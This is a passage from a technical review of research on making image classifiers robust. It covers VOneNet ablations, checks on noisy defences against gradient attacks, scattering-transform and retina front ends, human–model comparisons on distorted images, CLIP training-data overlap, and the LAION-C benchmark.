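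These results have the same pattern as the original ones, and the baseline is more realistic because it includes augmentation. The 2.2-point gain on corruptions is an estimate of what the VOneBlock adds to RandAugment in a small network. But RandAugment isn't designed for corruptions, so the gain over a method such as AugMix could be smaller.

### Taking the VOneBlock apart

The VOneNet team trained six altered versions of VOneResNet50 to find out which parts mattered. The table shows how each alteration changed accuracy, in percentage points.

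| Change to the VOneBlock | Attacked images | Corrupted images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No high-frequency filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No low-frequency filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Uniform instead of measured filter statistics | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

The noise improves accuracy under attack far more than any other component, but it lowers accuracy on corrupted and clean images. Without it, the network scores about 20.5% under attack, 41.5% on corrupted images and 74.3% on clean images. The filters and cells therefore give small gains over the plain ResNet-50, of 4.1 points under attack and 2.7 on corrupted images, but lower clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

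Removing the noise also raised accuracy by 12.0 points in fog and 10.0 points at low contrast, nearly as much as the full model had lost. The example above suggests why. Halving the contrast of the image cuts the simple cell's response from 0.8 to 0.4, but its noise only from 1.69 to 1.31. The ratio of response to noise drops by about a third, so a faint image is harder to recover.

The team added the same noise to the output of the plain ResNet-50's first stage and obtained less than half of the full model's total gain, averaged over attacks and corruptions. Adding noise to the V1 model raised this average by about 14.6 points, more than twice as much as in the plain network. The combined effect of the filters and the noise is therefore larger than their separate effects would suggest.

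The extra channels can't explain the gain in robustness to attacks. Versions of the VOneBlock with only 64 or 128 channels resisted attacks better than the standard version with 512, although they were less accurate on clean and corrupted images.

The ablations also weaken the project's original idea. VOneResNet50 predicts V1 responses about equally well with and without noise, but its accuracy under attack differs by 30.6 points between the two versions. How well a network predicts V1 is therefore not enough to explain its robustness, even though the two were correlated across the 30 CNNs.

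### Why noisy defences need extra checks

A robustness gain that depends on noise might come from a weak attack instead of a robust network. Attacks like PGD follow the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. In a noisy network, the gradient changes every time the noise is drawn.

The simple cell from the example shows the problem. Its noisy spike count is m + √m × ε, and the rate at which this count changes with m is

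1 + ε / (2√m)

This rate averages 1 over many draws, which correctly indicates that a higher m means a higher count. But when m is 0.35, the rate is negative whenever ε is below −1.18, which happens in about 12% of draws. An attacker who relies on one of those draws will push this unit in the wrong direction. Some of these mistakes cancel out across the network, but they can still weaken the attack and make the defence look better than it is.

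The remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws at each step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this method in 2018 to break a published defence that relied on randomness. Real spike counts also pose a problem because they are whole numbers, which have no useful gradient. The VOneBlock avoids this by adding continuous noise with the same variance.

The VOneNet team ran several checks:

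- They averaged the gradient over 10 draws at each step. At a budget of 1/255, this lowered VOneResNet50's accuracy from 36.4% to 30.3%, so a simpler attack would have overstated its robustness.
- They searched for better attack settings on 500 images, with up to 128 draws per step. Accuracy fell from 29.2% to 26.0%. Increasing the number of steps to 1,000 lowered it by only another half a point, and repeated random starts made no difference.
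- They confirmed that many steps worked better than one, and that large enough budgets brought accuracy down to zero. If the gradients had been useless, neither result would be expected.
- They switched the noise off after training, during both the attack and the test. The network kept more than half of its gain under attack.

The last check is the most convincing, because the attacker gets the same gradient every time when the network has no noise. A second attack on this version, which follows the boundary between right and wrong answers, left accuracy nearly the same as PGD did. Most of the gain must therefore come from what the later layers learned while the noise was on. Adding noise to the training images did not have this effect, since the network with noise and style training scored only 17.3% under attack.

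These checks support the gain at 1/255 but don't show that it holds at larger budgets. VOneResNet50 also still isn't comparable with the classifiers on RobustBench, which excludes models with random components.

### How noise can hide an attack

Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, examined how the noise protects a network. The noise makes one picture produce a cloud of possible responses instead of a single response. During training, the later layers learn to give the whole cloud the same label. If an attack moves the responses only a short distance, most still fall inside the original picture's cloud, so the label stays the same.

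To test this, they collected many noisy responses to a clean picture and to attacked versions of it, then trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. For weak attacks, the sets overlapped heavily. As the attacks grew stronger, the classifier separated them more easily and the network's accuracy fell.

The explanation also accounts for the loss of clean accuracy. More noise makes every cloud larger, so the clouds for cats and dogs begin to overlap too. Dapello, Feather and colleagues increased the noise in a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell steadily while accuracy under attack did not keep rising. They found a similar trade-off in a network that recognises spoken words. Adding noise after a model of the inner ear made that network nearly as robust as adversarial training did, and an intermediate amount of noise worked best.

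Adversarial training keeps the responses to slightly altered versions of a picture close together throughout the network, whereas in the noisy networks they spread out. Using both methods might therefore make a network more robust than using either alone, but this study did not combine them.

Dapello, Feather and colleagues replaced the V1-like noise with Gaussian noise that had the same strength in every unit, matched to the average strength of the original. The new network was only marginally less robust on ImageNet. Noise of about the right size is important, but it doesn't need to grow with a unit's response as it does in a real neuron.

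### Wavelets in place of monkey data

Su and Kempe asked whether the filters needed to come from V1 measurements. On CIFAR-10, they replaced the first layer of a three-layer CNN with either the VOneBlock or a scattering transform. A scattering transform applies wavelets, which are short wave patterns at several sizes and orientations. It takes the magnitude of each result, averages it over nearby positions and repeats the process. Its filters are defined mathematically, so they need neither training nor recordings from an animal.

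Su and Kempe added either the V1-like noise described above or Gaussian noise of a fixed size. They trained each design three times and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at the standard budget of 8/255, averaging the gradient over 10 draws of the noise at each step. In the table, the number after "fixed" is the standard deviation of the noise.

| First layer | Noise | Clean images | Attacked images (PGD) |
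|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | none | 64.4% | 0.9% |
| VOneBlock | V1-like | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| VOneBlock | fixed, 0.35 | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Random filters, not trained | V1-like | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| Scattering transform | none | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| Scattering transform | fixed, 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% |
| Scattering transform | fixed, 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% |
| Learned filters, adversarial training | none | 58.1% | 31.5% |

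At the standard budget, the VOneBlock's 9.5% accuracy is no better than guessing among ten classes, though an ordinary CNN scores zero. The scattering transform with a noise level of 0.1 has similar clean accuracy and more than twice the accuracy under attack. Neither is very robust without noise. The results with random filters show that combining noise with fixed filters isn't enough, which fits the earlier finding that noise helped a plain ResNet-50 much less than it helped the V1 model.

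Su and Kempe also concluded that the VOneBlock needs V1-like noise, because Gaussian noise of a fixed size gave it almost no protection. The comparison isn't fair, because the standard deviation of their fixed noise was at most 0.35, while that of the V1-like noise is at least 0.76 in every unit. When Dapello, Feather and colleagues matched the two kinds of noise in size, they found little difference.

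The comparison between the VOneBlock and the scattering transform has a similar weakness. On these images, the VOneBlock produces 524,288 values and the scattering transform only 15,552. Later layers can average out much more of the noise in the VOneBlock's larger output, so the same amount of noise per value may hide less of an attack. Su and Kempe also tried several noise levels for the scattering transform but used the default settings for the V1-like noise, so a tuned VOneBlock might have done better.

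Su and Kempe tested the networks with both PGD and the version of AutoAttack meant for random models. AutoAttack should be the stronger test, and it did lower the accuracy of the adversarially trained network from 31.5% under PGD to 26.2%. But accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under PGD for the VOneBlock with V1-like noise (27.6% against 9.5%) and for the scattering transform with a noise level of 0.2 (39.9% against 24.8%). A stronger attack can't leave a network more accurate, so AutoAttack must have worked poorly on these noisy models. The PGD figures are the better guide, though they are still only upper limits on robust accuracy.

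The scattering transform in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys* differs less from a model of V1 than the title suggests. The wavelets in a scattering transform are usually very similar to Gabor filters, and taking the size of their output is almost the same calculation as the one for complex cells. Su and Kempe mainly removed the detailed measurements from monkeys. Their result is good evidence that a network can gain this kind of robustness without those measurements, but much weaker evidence against V1-like processing in general.

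Shah and Raj's method also depends heavily on noise. It imitates human peripheral vision by blurring the image and removing colour away from a chosen point. When they removed its parts one at a time, removing the noise added during training reduced robustness to attack more than removing any other part, including the blur.

### Do the measured filter statistics help?

The case for exact measurements is stronger on corrupted images. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) compared two versions of the VOneBlock in front of ResNet-18. One sampled its filter properties from the measured distributions, and the other sampled each property uniformly from the same range. They removed the noise from both versions, trained four networks of each kind on Tiny ImageNet, and tested them on all 15 common corruptions.

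The uniform version was 8.72% less accurate on corrupted images in relative terms. Averaged over the corruptions, this is a difference of about two points:

| Network | Corrupted images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22.1% | 57.7% |
| Uniform filter statistics | 21.8% | 55.7% |
| Measured filter statistics | 23.9% | 56.6% |

The version with measured statistics did better than the uniform one on every corruption, although some differences were tiny. Uniform filters gave no gain over the plain network, so in this setting the whole benefit of the VOneBlock depended on the choice of filters. But that benefit was only 1.7 points, and it came with a loss of 1.1 points on clean images.

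To find the reason, Barbulescu and colleagues looked at how the next layer used the filters. That layer gave similar weights to similar filters in both versions, so the difference came from the mix of filters available. In real V1 neurons, size and frequency are related, and some combinations rarely occur. Uniform sampling includes these combinations, some of which had a large influence on the later layers. They argue that the measured version was not just ignoring fine detail, because both versions had similar numbers of high-frequency filters.

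The effect was smaller in the original ablation on ImageNet, where uniform sampling lowered corruption accuracy by 1.1 points, raised accuracy under attack by 0.4 and caused no significant loss overall. Measured statistics helped on corruptions in both studies, but by different amounts. The setups also differed in several ways that could matter. The ImageNet models had noise, a deeper network and larger images, and their filters reached only half the maximum frequency of those used for Tiny ImageNet.

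The 2023 paper shows that the measured distributions are a good source of filters, but not that they are "necessary", the word used in its title. Uniform sampling is only one alternative, and a poor one if it includes unhelpful filters. An engineer could choose a better set by trial and error, or let the network learn its filters from images with suitable augmentation.

### Combining different versions of V1

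Since different parts of the VOneBlock help with different corruptions, combining several versions might work better than using one. In *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions* (2021), Baidya, Dapello and colleagues trained eight versions with ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet and averaged their outputs. One version, which had only low-frequency filters, scored 34.3% on zoom blur, compared with 16.6% for the plain network, but only 39.0% on clean images. Other versions made up for such losses in the combined model.

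The combined model scored 38% higher, in relative terms, than a single plain ResNet-18 on corrupted images, and matched its accuracy on clean ones. Much of this gain could come from using eight networks, so Baidya and colleagues also combined eight plain ResNet-18s that differed only in their random starting points. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, a single ResNet-18 scored 23.2%, the eight plain networks 25.3% and the eight V1 versions 31.0%. The fair estimate of the gain is therefore 5.6 points. On clean images, the V1 versions scored 3.6 points lower than the eight plain networks, 59.3% against 62.9%.

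That is a much larger gain on corruptions than a single VOneBlock gave on ImageNet, but running eight networks takes about eight times as much computation. Baidya and colleagues tried to avoid this by training one network to reproduce the outputs of all eight. This worked best when the single network had a VOneBlock without noise. That network beat the plain ResNet-18 by about three points on corruptions and nearly matched it on clean images. A plain ResNet-18 trained the same way barely improved, so the V1 filters contributed something here that the training method alone did not. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) later improved results on corruptions by adding a model of the retina before the VOneBlock, in networks called EVNets.

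## 2021 to 2025: large datasets and transformers catch up with people on distorted images

While some researchers tested V1 front ends and neural losses on small networks, others trained much larger networks without any added biology. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos et al., 2021) compared how accurately people and models classified the same distorted images. The best models were more accurate than people on most kinds of distortion.

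### People and models sort the same pictures

Ninety people made 85,120 judgements in a darkened room. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and the participant clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. The short display and the noise limited the brain's use of feedback connections, so that people could be compared with networks that mostly pass signals in one direction. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time.

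The pictures came in 17 sets. Twelve contained photographs degraded by noise, blur, low contrast, false colours, rotation and similar changes, often at several strengths. The other five contained sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs restyled as paintings, and the images with conflicting shape and texture. Between four and ten people judged each set, and they all saw the same pictures, so the study could compare individual errors as well as overall accuracy.

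Of the 52 models, 24 were standard CNNs trained on ImageNet. The rest differed in their training data, architecture or objective (the task the network is trained to do). The table shows a selection. CLIP was trained to match 400 million pictures to their captions, and Noisy Student is a large CNN trained partly on labels predicted by another network.

| Model | Type | Training images | Accuracy, average of 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
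|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 (BiT-M version) | CNN | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL version) | CNN | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.21 |
| CLIP | transformer | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.28 |
| ViT-L | transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.21 |
| Noisy Student | CNN | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.17 |

ViT-L and Noisy Student were more accurate than people on average, Noisy Student by a wide margin. People were still more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, conflict images and blurred photographs. Much of the texture is missing or misleading in four of these five sets.

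Noisy Student, the most accurate model, made less humanlike errors than the plain ResNet-50, while CLIP had the highest error consistency with people of all 52 models. On the 12 sets where the best models beat people, more accurate models did not make more humanlike errors, partly because a difference in accuracy between a model and people limits their error consistency. On the five sets where people were more accurate, a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency almost perfectly.

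Training images seemed to affect a network's errors more than its architecture did. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two CNNs trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.68 with each other. Two ResNet-50s had an error consistency of only 0.10 when one had trained on ImageNet and the other on a version repainted in artistic styles. On silhouettes, the two values were much closer, at 0.71 and 0.67. If this pattern is general, changing the training images may do more to make errors humanlike than adding a V1 front end.

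The study also included five adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. The strongest adversarial training reduced average accuracy from 54.5% to 50.1%, but it increased shape bias and raised error consistency from 0.18 to 0.24. Rotating images by 90 degrees cut the adversarially trained networks' accuracy by about half. Adversarial training can therefore make a network more resistant to attack and its errors more humanlike while making it worse at handling ordinary distortions.

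### Data, architecture or objective?

The three versions of ResNet-50 in the table give a rough idea of how much more training data helps. Increasing the training set from 1.3 million to 14 million images added 9.5 points, and a further increase to 940 million added only 2.3. The three versions also differed in their labels and training methods, so the gains may not come from the number of images alone.

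Geirhos and colleagues used regression to separate the influences on accuracy and error consistency across all 52 models. A larger training set had a strong effect on accuracy. Using a transformer had no significant effect on accuracy by itself, but the benefit of more data differed between transformers and CNNs. Both a large training set and a transformer design improved error consistency. The main text mentions the transformer effect when discussing accuracy, but the appendix reports it only for error consistency. The regression can separate these influences only roughly, because just 12 of the models had trained on more than ImageNet and just six were transformers.

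CLIP is hard to place in such an analysis because it differs from a standard CNN in data, architecture and objective. To test whether its labels explained its success, the team used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, which gave no real improvement. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer did poorly on most of the distortions. Training on captions was therefore not enough, and the team concluded that the objective and the architecture work in combination.

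*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) provides a cleaner comparison. It tests vision transformers and ResNets of several sizes, each pretrained on one of three datasets and then trained further on ImageNet. The table shows results for two models of similar size. ViT-L/16 has 307 million weights and cuts images into 16-pixel patches, while ResNet-101x3 is a widened ResNet with 401 million weights. The ImageNet-C averages include four extra corruptions, so they aren't exactly comparable with figures from other studies.

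| Pretraining images | ImageNet-C, ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-C, ResNet-101x3 | ImageNet-R, ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-R, ResNet-101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 49.3% | 53.4% | 17.9% | 24.5% |
| 12.8 million | 70.0% | 63.1% | 40.6% | 35.9% |
| 300 million | 76.1% | 69.2% | 65.3% | 62.6% |

Convolution is a built-in assumption about images, so the table tests the general argument about priors. The convolutional network did better with 1.3 million images, but with 12.8 million the transformer was ahead by 6.9 points on corruptions and 4.7 on renditions. The two networks had nearly the same clean accuracy with the larger dataset (85.1% and 84.5%), so better overall classification doesn't fully explain the transformer's lead on corruptions.

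The amount of training data transformers need to overtake CNNs varies by model. Bhojanapalli and colleagues write that transformers trained on little data are less robust than ResNets of comparable size, but their results include an exception. After training on ImageNet alone, ViT-B/16, with 86 million weights, scored 52.2% on ImageNet-C, compared with 51.1% for a ResNet with 207 million weights.

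More data also did little to help networks too small to use it. A standard-width ResNet-50 scored 46.1% on ImageNet-C with the smallest dataset, 53.0% with the middle one and 51.3% with the largest. Among transformers trained only on ImageNet, the larger ViT-L/16 did worse than ViT-B/16. After pretraining on 300 million images, ViT-L/16 scored higher, at 76.1% compared with 67.7% for ViT-B/16.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found a far larger effect of data on ViT-L/16 than Geirhos and colleagues, who found that going from ImageNet to 14 million images raised the accuracy of the same type of transformer by only 2.7 points. Geirhos and colleagues took the two versions from different public collections, so differences in training may have hidden part of the effect. The two studies also used different test images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues used models from a single source, which makes their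 estimate more reliable.

Larger datasets did not help as much against adversarial attacks. Bhojanapalli and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with eight steps of PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. As the pretraining set grew, accuracy rose from 13.0% to 19.7% for ViT-L/16 but fell from 14.3% to 5.4% for ViT-B/16. None of the models they attacked reached 25%. VOneResNet50, which has a noisy V1 front end, had reached 30.3% under the same pixel limit after training on ImageNet alone. The comparison is only a loose one because the image sizes and attack settings differed. Still, it suggests that scale had not made biological priors redundant for this kind of robustness.

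### Had the models already trained on such pictures?

Web-trained models may have achieved some of these scores because they were trained on similar pictures. Two studies tested this for drawings and other renditions by removing such pictures from the training data and retraining CLIP from scratch.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes. About 3.1% of the sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was about 69% on sketches with a duplicate in the training data and 35% on those with no close match.

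To remove this advantage, the team measured how similar two pictures are by comparing CLIP's internal features for them. The filtering then worked as follows:

- For each test sketch, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set.
- Remove every web picture that is more similar to the sketch than that one.
- Train CLIP on what is left.

Filtering removed 8.3 million of about 201 million web pictures, so that the remaining data resembled the test set of sketches no more closely than ImageNet does. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach only about 14% on the sketches. The same procedure for ImageNet-R lowered CLIP's accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Close lookalikes in the training data therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

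But the filter left many drawings in the training data. If the test set contained a sketch of a dog, the filter removed similar dog sketches but could leave sketches of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that at least 6.4% of the filtered data still consisted of renditions, such as drawings.

For the new study, the team labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. The classifiers were strict enough that about 98% of the images they accepted as natural really were, and this produced a training set of 57 million images. The team trained one CLIP model on this set and others on equally large sets that included renditions, then tested all the models on images sorted in the same way.

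| Training set of 57 million images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that adding more photographs would not remove it. The two studies are compatible because CLIP can do without near-copies of the test sketches and still need training on drawings of some kind. Its success on ImageNet-R is therefore weak evidence that it can handle a kind of image it has never trained on.

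Both experiments concern domain shift. Neither removed foggy, noisy or blurred photographs from the training data, so they don't show how much of the progress on common corruptions came from training on similar images. It would also be harder to decide which photographs to remove, since many ordinary ones are slightly blurred or noisy.

### Six distortions designed to be new

Li and colleagues, the team behind LAION-C, took the opposite approach and kept the training data but changed the test. They designed six distortions that they expected to be rare even among billions of web images:

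- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the picture with other photographs of a similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs over it.
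- Luminance Checkerboard makes alternate squares of a 14-by-14 grid much lighter or darker.

Each distortion has five strengths. The team applied them to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes, which gave 131,040 test images.

The LAION-C paper gives three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. Searches of the LAION collection easily turned up pictures that looked like ImageNet-C's corruptions. Models were also less accurate on LAION-C, even when both tests used the same 16 classes. Finally, the paper compares each test's images with LAION's using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, computed here from CLIP features. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

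The difficulty of LAION-C is weak evidence that its distortions are new to web-trained models, because a distortion can be hard without being new. The searches confirm that the web contains fog and JPEG artefacts, but they don't show that it lacks mosaics or glitch art. The feature distance is more direct evidence, although heavier damage might also increase it. LAION-C is probably less familiar to these models than ImageNet-C, but it is unlikely to be entirely new to them.

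### Where people held on

Nineteen students each judged 600 of the distorted pictures. They could look at each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the 2021 experiment. Each student worked on two distortions, so only about six students judged each distortion. Li and colleagues tested 58 models, and the table gives the highest score among the 18 whose detailed results they list.

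| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% | 20.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% | 18.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% | 7.0% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 23.4% |
| All six | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% | 19.9% |

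The best people beat the best model on Mosaic and matched it on Glitched. They also beat every model on the strongest version of Vertical Lines. The best model did much better than the best people on the other three distortions. ResNet-50, the network used in many of the experiments with biological priors, scored far below the average person on all six.

EVA-G, a very large transformer, ranked first overall. It was pretrained on about 30 million images with masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. A large transformer pretrained on two billion captioned images scored only 57.3%, so the number of images alone does not explain the ranking. Architecture alone does not explain it either, since a large CNN pretrained on the same captioned images reached 54.8%.

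Li and colleagues suggest that training to fill in hidden parts of images could explain why some models recognize covered objects so well. The results only partly support this. BEiT-v2, another transformer trained this way, did well on Stickers (43.8%) but very badly on Geometric Shapes (11.8%).

High scores on Stickers may come from using the background rather than from better object recognition. At the highest strength, the patches cover about 92% of the object, so a model has little to go on except the background. If the background is water, "boat" is a good guess. Such guesses work on a benchmark of typical photographs, but they could fail on a boat parked on a driveway.

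The errors also suggested that models and people use different strategies. Li and colleagues report that error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, although the figure caption gives 0.15 to 0.45. They conclude that recent models have become more accurate without becoming more humanlike, and that higher accuracy may now indicate a less humanlike strategy.

This conclusion needs some caution because each distorted picture had only one human answer, so the study could not compare 0.4 with the agreement between two people. Because the values are low, a person's answers are still a poor guide to where these models will fail. Later studies examined this problem with newer models.

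### What practice is worth

To check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify them, Li and colleagues trained one large transformer further on 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. At the highest strength of Mosaic, accuracy rose from 14.7% to 47.7%. The paper's tables give different original scores for the model on Geometric Shapes and Stickers, so the gains on those two are less certain.

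The team does not recommend this as a way to make models robust, since it only prepares them for distortions the developer already knows about. But if examples of a mosaic can add 35 points, foggy and blurred photographs in a web dataset could account for a good part of the progress on ImageNet-C.

The networks with V1 front ends weren't trained on distorted images like these, which complicates comparing them with web-trained models. The difference in training matters when images are distorted in ways that nobody anticipated. It doesn't matter to a user who only needs to classify foggy photographs, for whom the web-trained model is the better choice.

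### A higher baseline and a weaker test

On corrupted images, a biological prior now has to improve on a much stronger baseline. The V1 front end added 1.2 points to ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C, while larger pretraining sets added 26.8 points to ViT-L/16's. Differences in the networks and scoring are too small to explain that gap. None of the large comparisons included a network with a V1 front end or a neural loss, so they do not measure how much either would add to a large model. They do show that a network can match people's accuracy on most of these distortions without either.

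ImageNet-C has also become a poor way to tell strong models apart. On the 16-class version, the better models reached similar scores, while their scores on LAION-C remained widely spread. Li and colleagues also ranked 40 models that scored at least 60% on the full ImageNet-C. The rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about one pair of models in six was in the opposite order on the two benchmarks. If a prior added two points to a web-trained model's ImageNet-C score, it would be unclear whether the model handled new kinds of damage better or only familiar ones.

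LAION-C is better for testing a prior in a large model, and other researchers have started to use it. *Back to Source* (2026), for example, used LAION-C's six distortions to test methods that adapt a trained model to unfamiliar images. The models in the original comparison, including the chatbots GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%), date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

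*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to pick the corruptions most relevant to each of several fields. Larger transformers were still generally the most robust of the CLIP-type models tested.

Even a familiar corruption can sharply reduce a large pretrained model's accuracy when the image contains little information. *Semantic Apertures* (2026) tested DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, on images that showed only an object's shape. Heavy fog reduced its accuracy from 54.2% to 15.0%. Its accuracy was 6.5% in the final version of the test, which included competing picture content.

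The best people still beat the best models on mosaic images, which pose a similar problem because each tile contains misleading detail and only the overall arrangement shows the object. A V1 front end is not an obvious remedy, because its filters respond to local edges and a mosaic is full of edges that belong to the tile pictures rather than the object. A prior taken from later stages such as IT, where responses depend more on the whole object, might help more.

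## 2024 to 2025: newer biological methods against stronger baselines

Most of the early studies compared a biological prior with a plain network, which good augmentation can also beat. Two methods from 2025 were compared with somewhat stronger baselines. EVNets, which add a model of the retina and thalamus to the VOneNets, were trained with and without a strong augmentation method. The developmental visual diet changes the training images, not the network. The images start out as blurred, faint and colourless as a newborn's view and slowly improve.

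### A retina in front of the cortex

In a VOneNet, the fixed model of V1 (the VOneBlock) works directly on the pixels. Piper and colleagues put a second fixed model, the SubcorticalBlock, between the pixels and the VOneBlock. Three of its four channels imitate P cells, which respond to fine detail and compare red with green, green with red, and blue with yellow. The fourth imitates M cells, which ignore colour and respond to a spot about one and a half times as wide.

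The block first adapts to the overall brightness of the image:

adapted value = (pixel value − mean) / mean

The mean covers the whole image. If a pixel's value is 0.6 and the mean is 0.4, the result is 0.5. Halving the light reduces these to 0.3 and 0.2, but the result is still 0.5. Piper and colleagues originally planned to use a local mean, but their fitting procedure kept widening the area until it covered nearly the whole image.

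Next comes a difference-of-Gaussians filter, which compares a small spot with its surroundings. The weight at distance r from the centre is

weight = exp(−r²/c²) − k × exp(−r²/s²)

where c is the radius of the centre, s is the radius of the surround and k is the relative strength of the surround. For P cells, c is about 1.5 pixels and s about 7. The filter responds strongly to a small bright spot on a dark background and less to an evenly bright area.

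Contrast normalization then divides each response by a measure of the contrast nearby:

normalized response = response / (a + local contrast)ⁿ

For M cells, the fitted values are a = 0.19 and n = 0.81. P cells have a = 1 and n = 1. If the response and the local contrast both double from 0.2 to 0.4, the output of M cells rises by only 43%, from 0.43 to 0.61, while the output of P cells rises by 71%.

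Finally, the block adds noise. Real neurons in the retina and thalamus are less variable than those in V1, so Piper and colleagues split the noise between the two blocks and kept the total at V1's level.

To set the parameters, the team simulated classic experiments in which physiologists show an animal moving stripes. They measured six properties of the simulated cells, such as the size of the centre and how much a large pattern suppresses the response, and searched for the parameters that minimised

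loss = sum of [log₂(simulated value / measured value)]²

A property that is half or twice its measured value adds 1 to the loss. The fit was uneven. The centre radius of the P cells was 0.041 degrees against a measured 0.042, but the radius over which a pattern suppresses them was 0.226 degrees against a measured 0.564. Several parameters also ended at the edge of their search range. The block is therefore a reasonable but rough approximation of the early visual system.

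### More shape, less weather

Piper and colleagues trained each network three times on ImageNet, with ResNet-50 behind the front end. They also improved the VOneBlock by adding filters for finer detail. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Images | ResNet-50 | VOneResNet50 | EVResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 29.2% | 35.9% | 39.6% |
| Blur | 34.6% | 34.8% | 37.5% |
| Weather | 36.1% | 32.6% | 30.6% |
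| Digital | 49.5% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Clean | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |

Shape bias rose from 18.8% for the plain network to 31.6% with the VOneBlock and 48.9% with both blocks. Accuracy improved most on noisy images, by 10.4 points, but fell by 5.5 points on images with weather effects.

The loss on weather is surprising because the front end evens out brightness and contrast. Fog may be hard for it because fog adds light to a scene instead of scaling the light already there. In the example above, mixing the image equally with white raises the value of 0.6 to 0.8 and the mean from 0.4 to 0.7. The adapted value then drops from 0.5 to 0.14, and the P cells' weak normalization restores little of what was lost. The noise makes such faint responses harder to use, as it did in the original VOneNets.

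The 2024 precursor, *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, improved accuracy on all four groups of corruptions, including weather. Its retina model had no noise, but it also used a local mean for light adaptation and Tiny ImageNet's small images, so noise may not be the only reason its results differ from the later work's.

The average gain under domain shift also combines very different results. Accuracy rose by 13.0 points on ImageNet-Drawing and 5.9 on ImageNet-Cartoon, which are ordinary test photographs put through software filters. It rose by 2.7 points on the real artworks and toys in ImageNet-R and fell by 0.6 on the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch. Piper and colleagues chose test sets where they expected early vision to help, so the average probably overstates the benefit for new kinds of images in general.

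### The gain with and without PRIME

Augmentation is the obvious alternative to a front end like this. One method, PRIME, applies random transformations to the training images, making them as varied as possible while keeping the object recognizable. After normal training, Piper and colleagues trained the plain ResNet-50, the VOneNet and the EVNet for another 50 passes through the data with PRIME, so the front end's marginal gain can be calculated with and without strong augmentation.

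| Images | Gain without PRIME | Gain with PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 41.9 − 39.1 = 2.8 | 53.2 − 52.6 = 0.6 |
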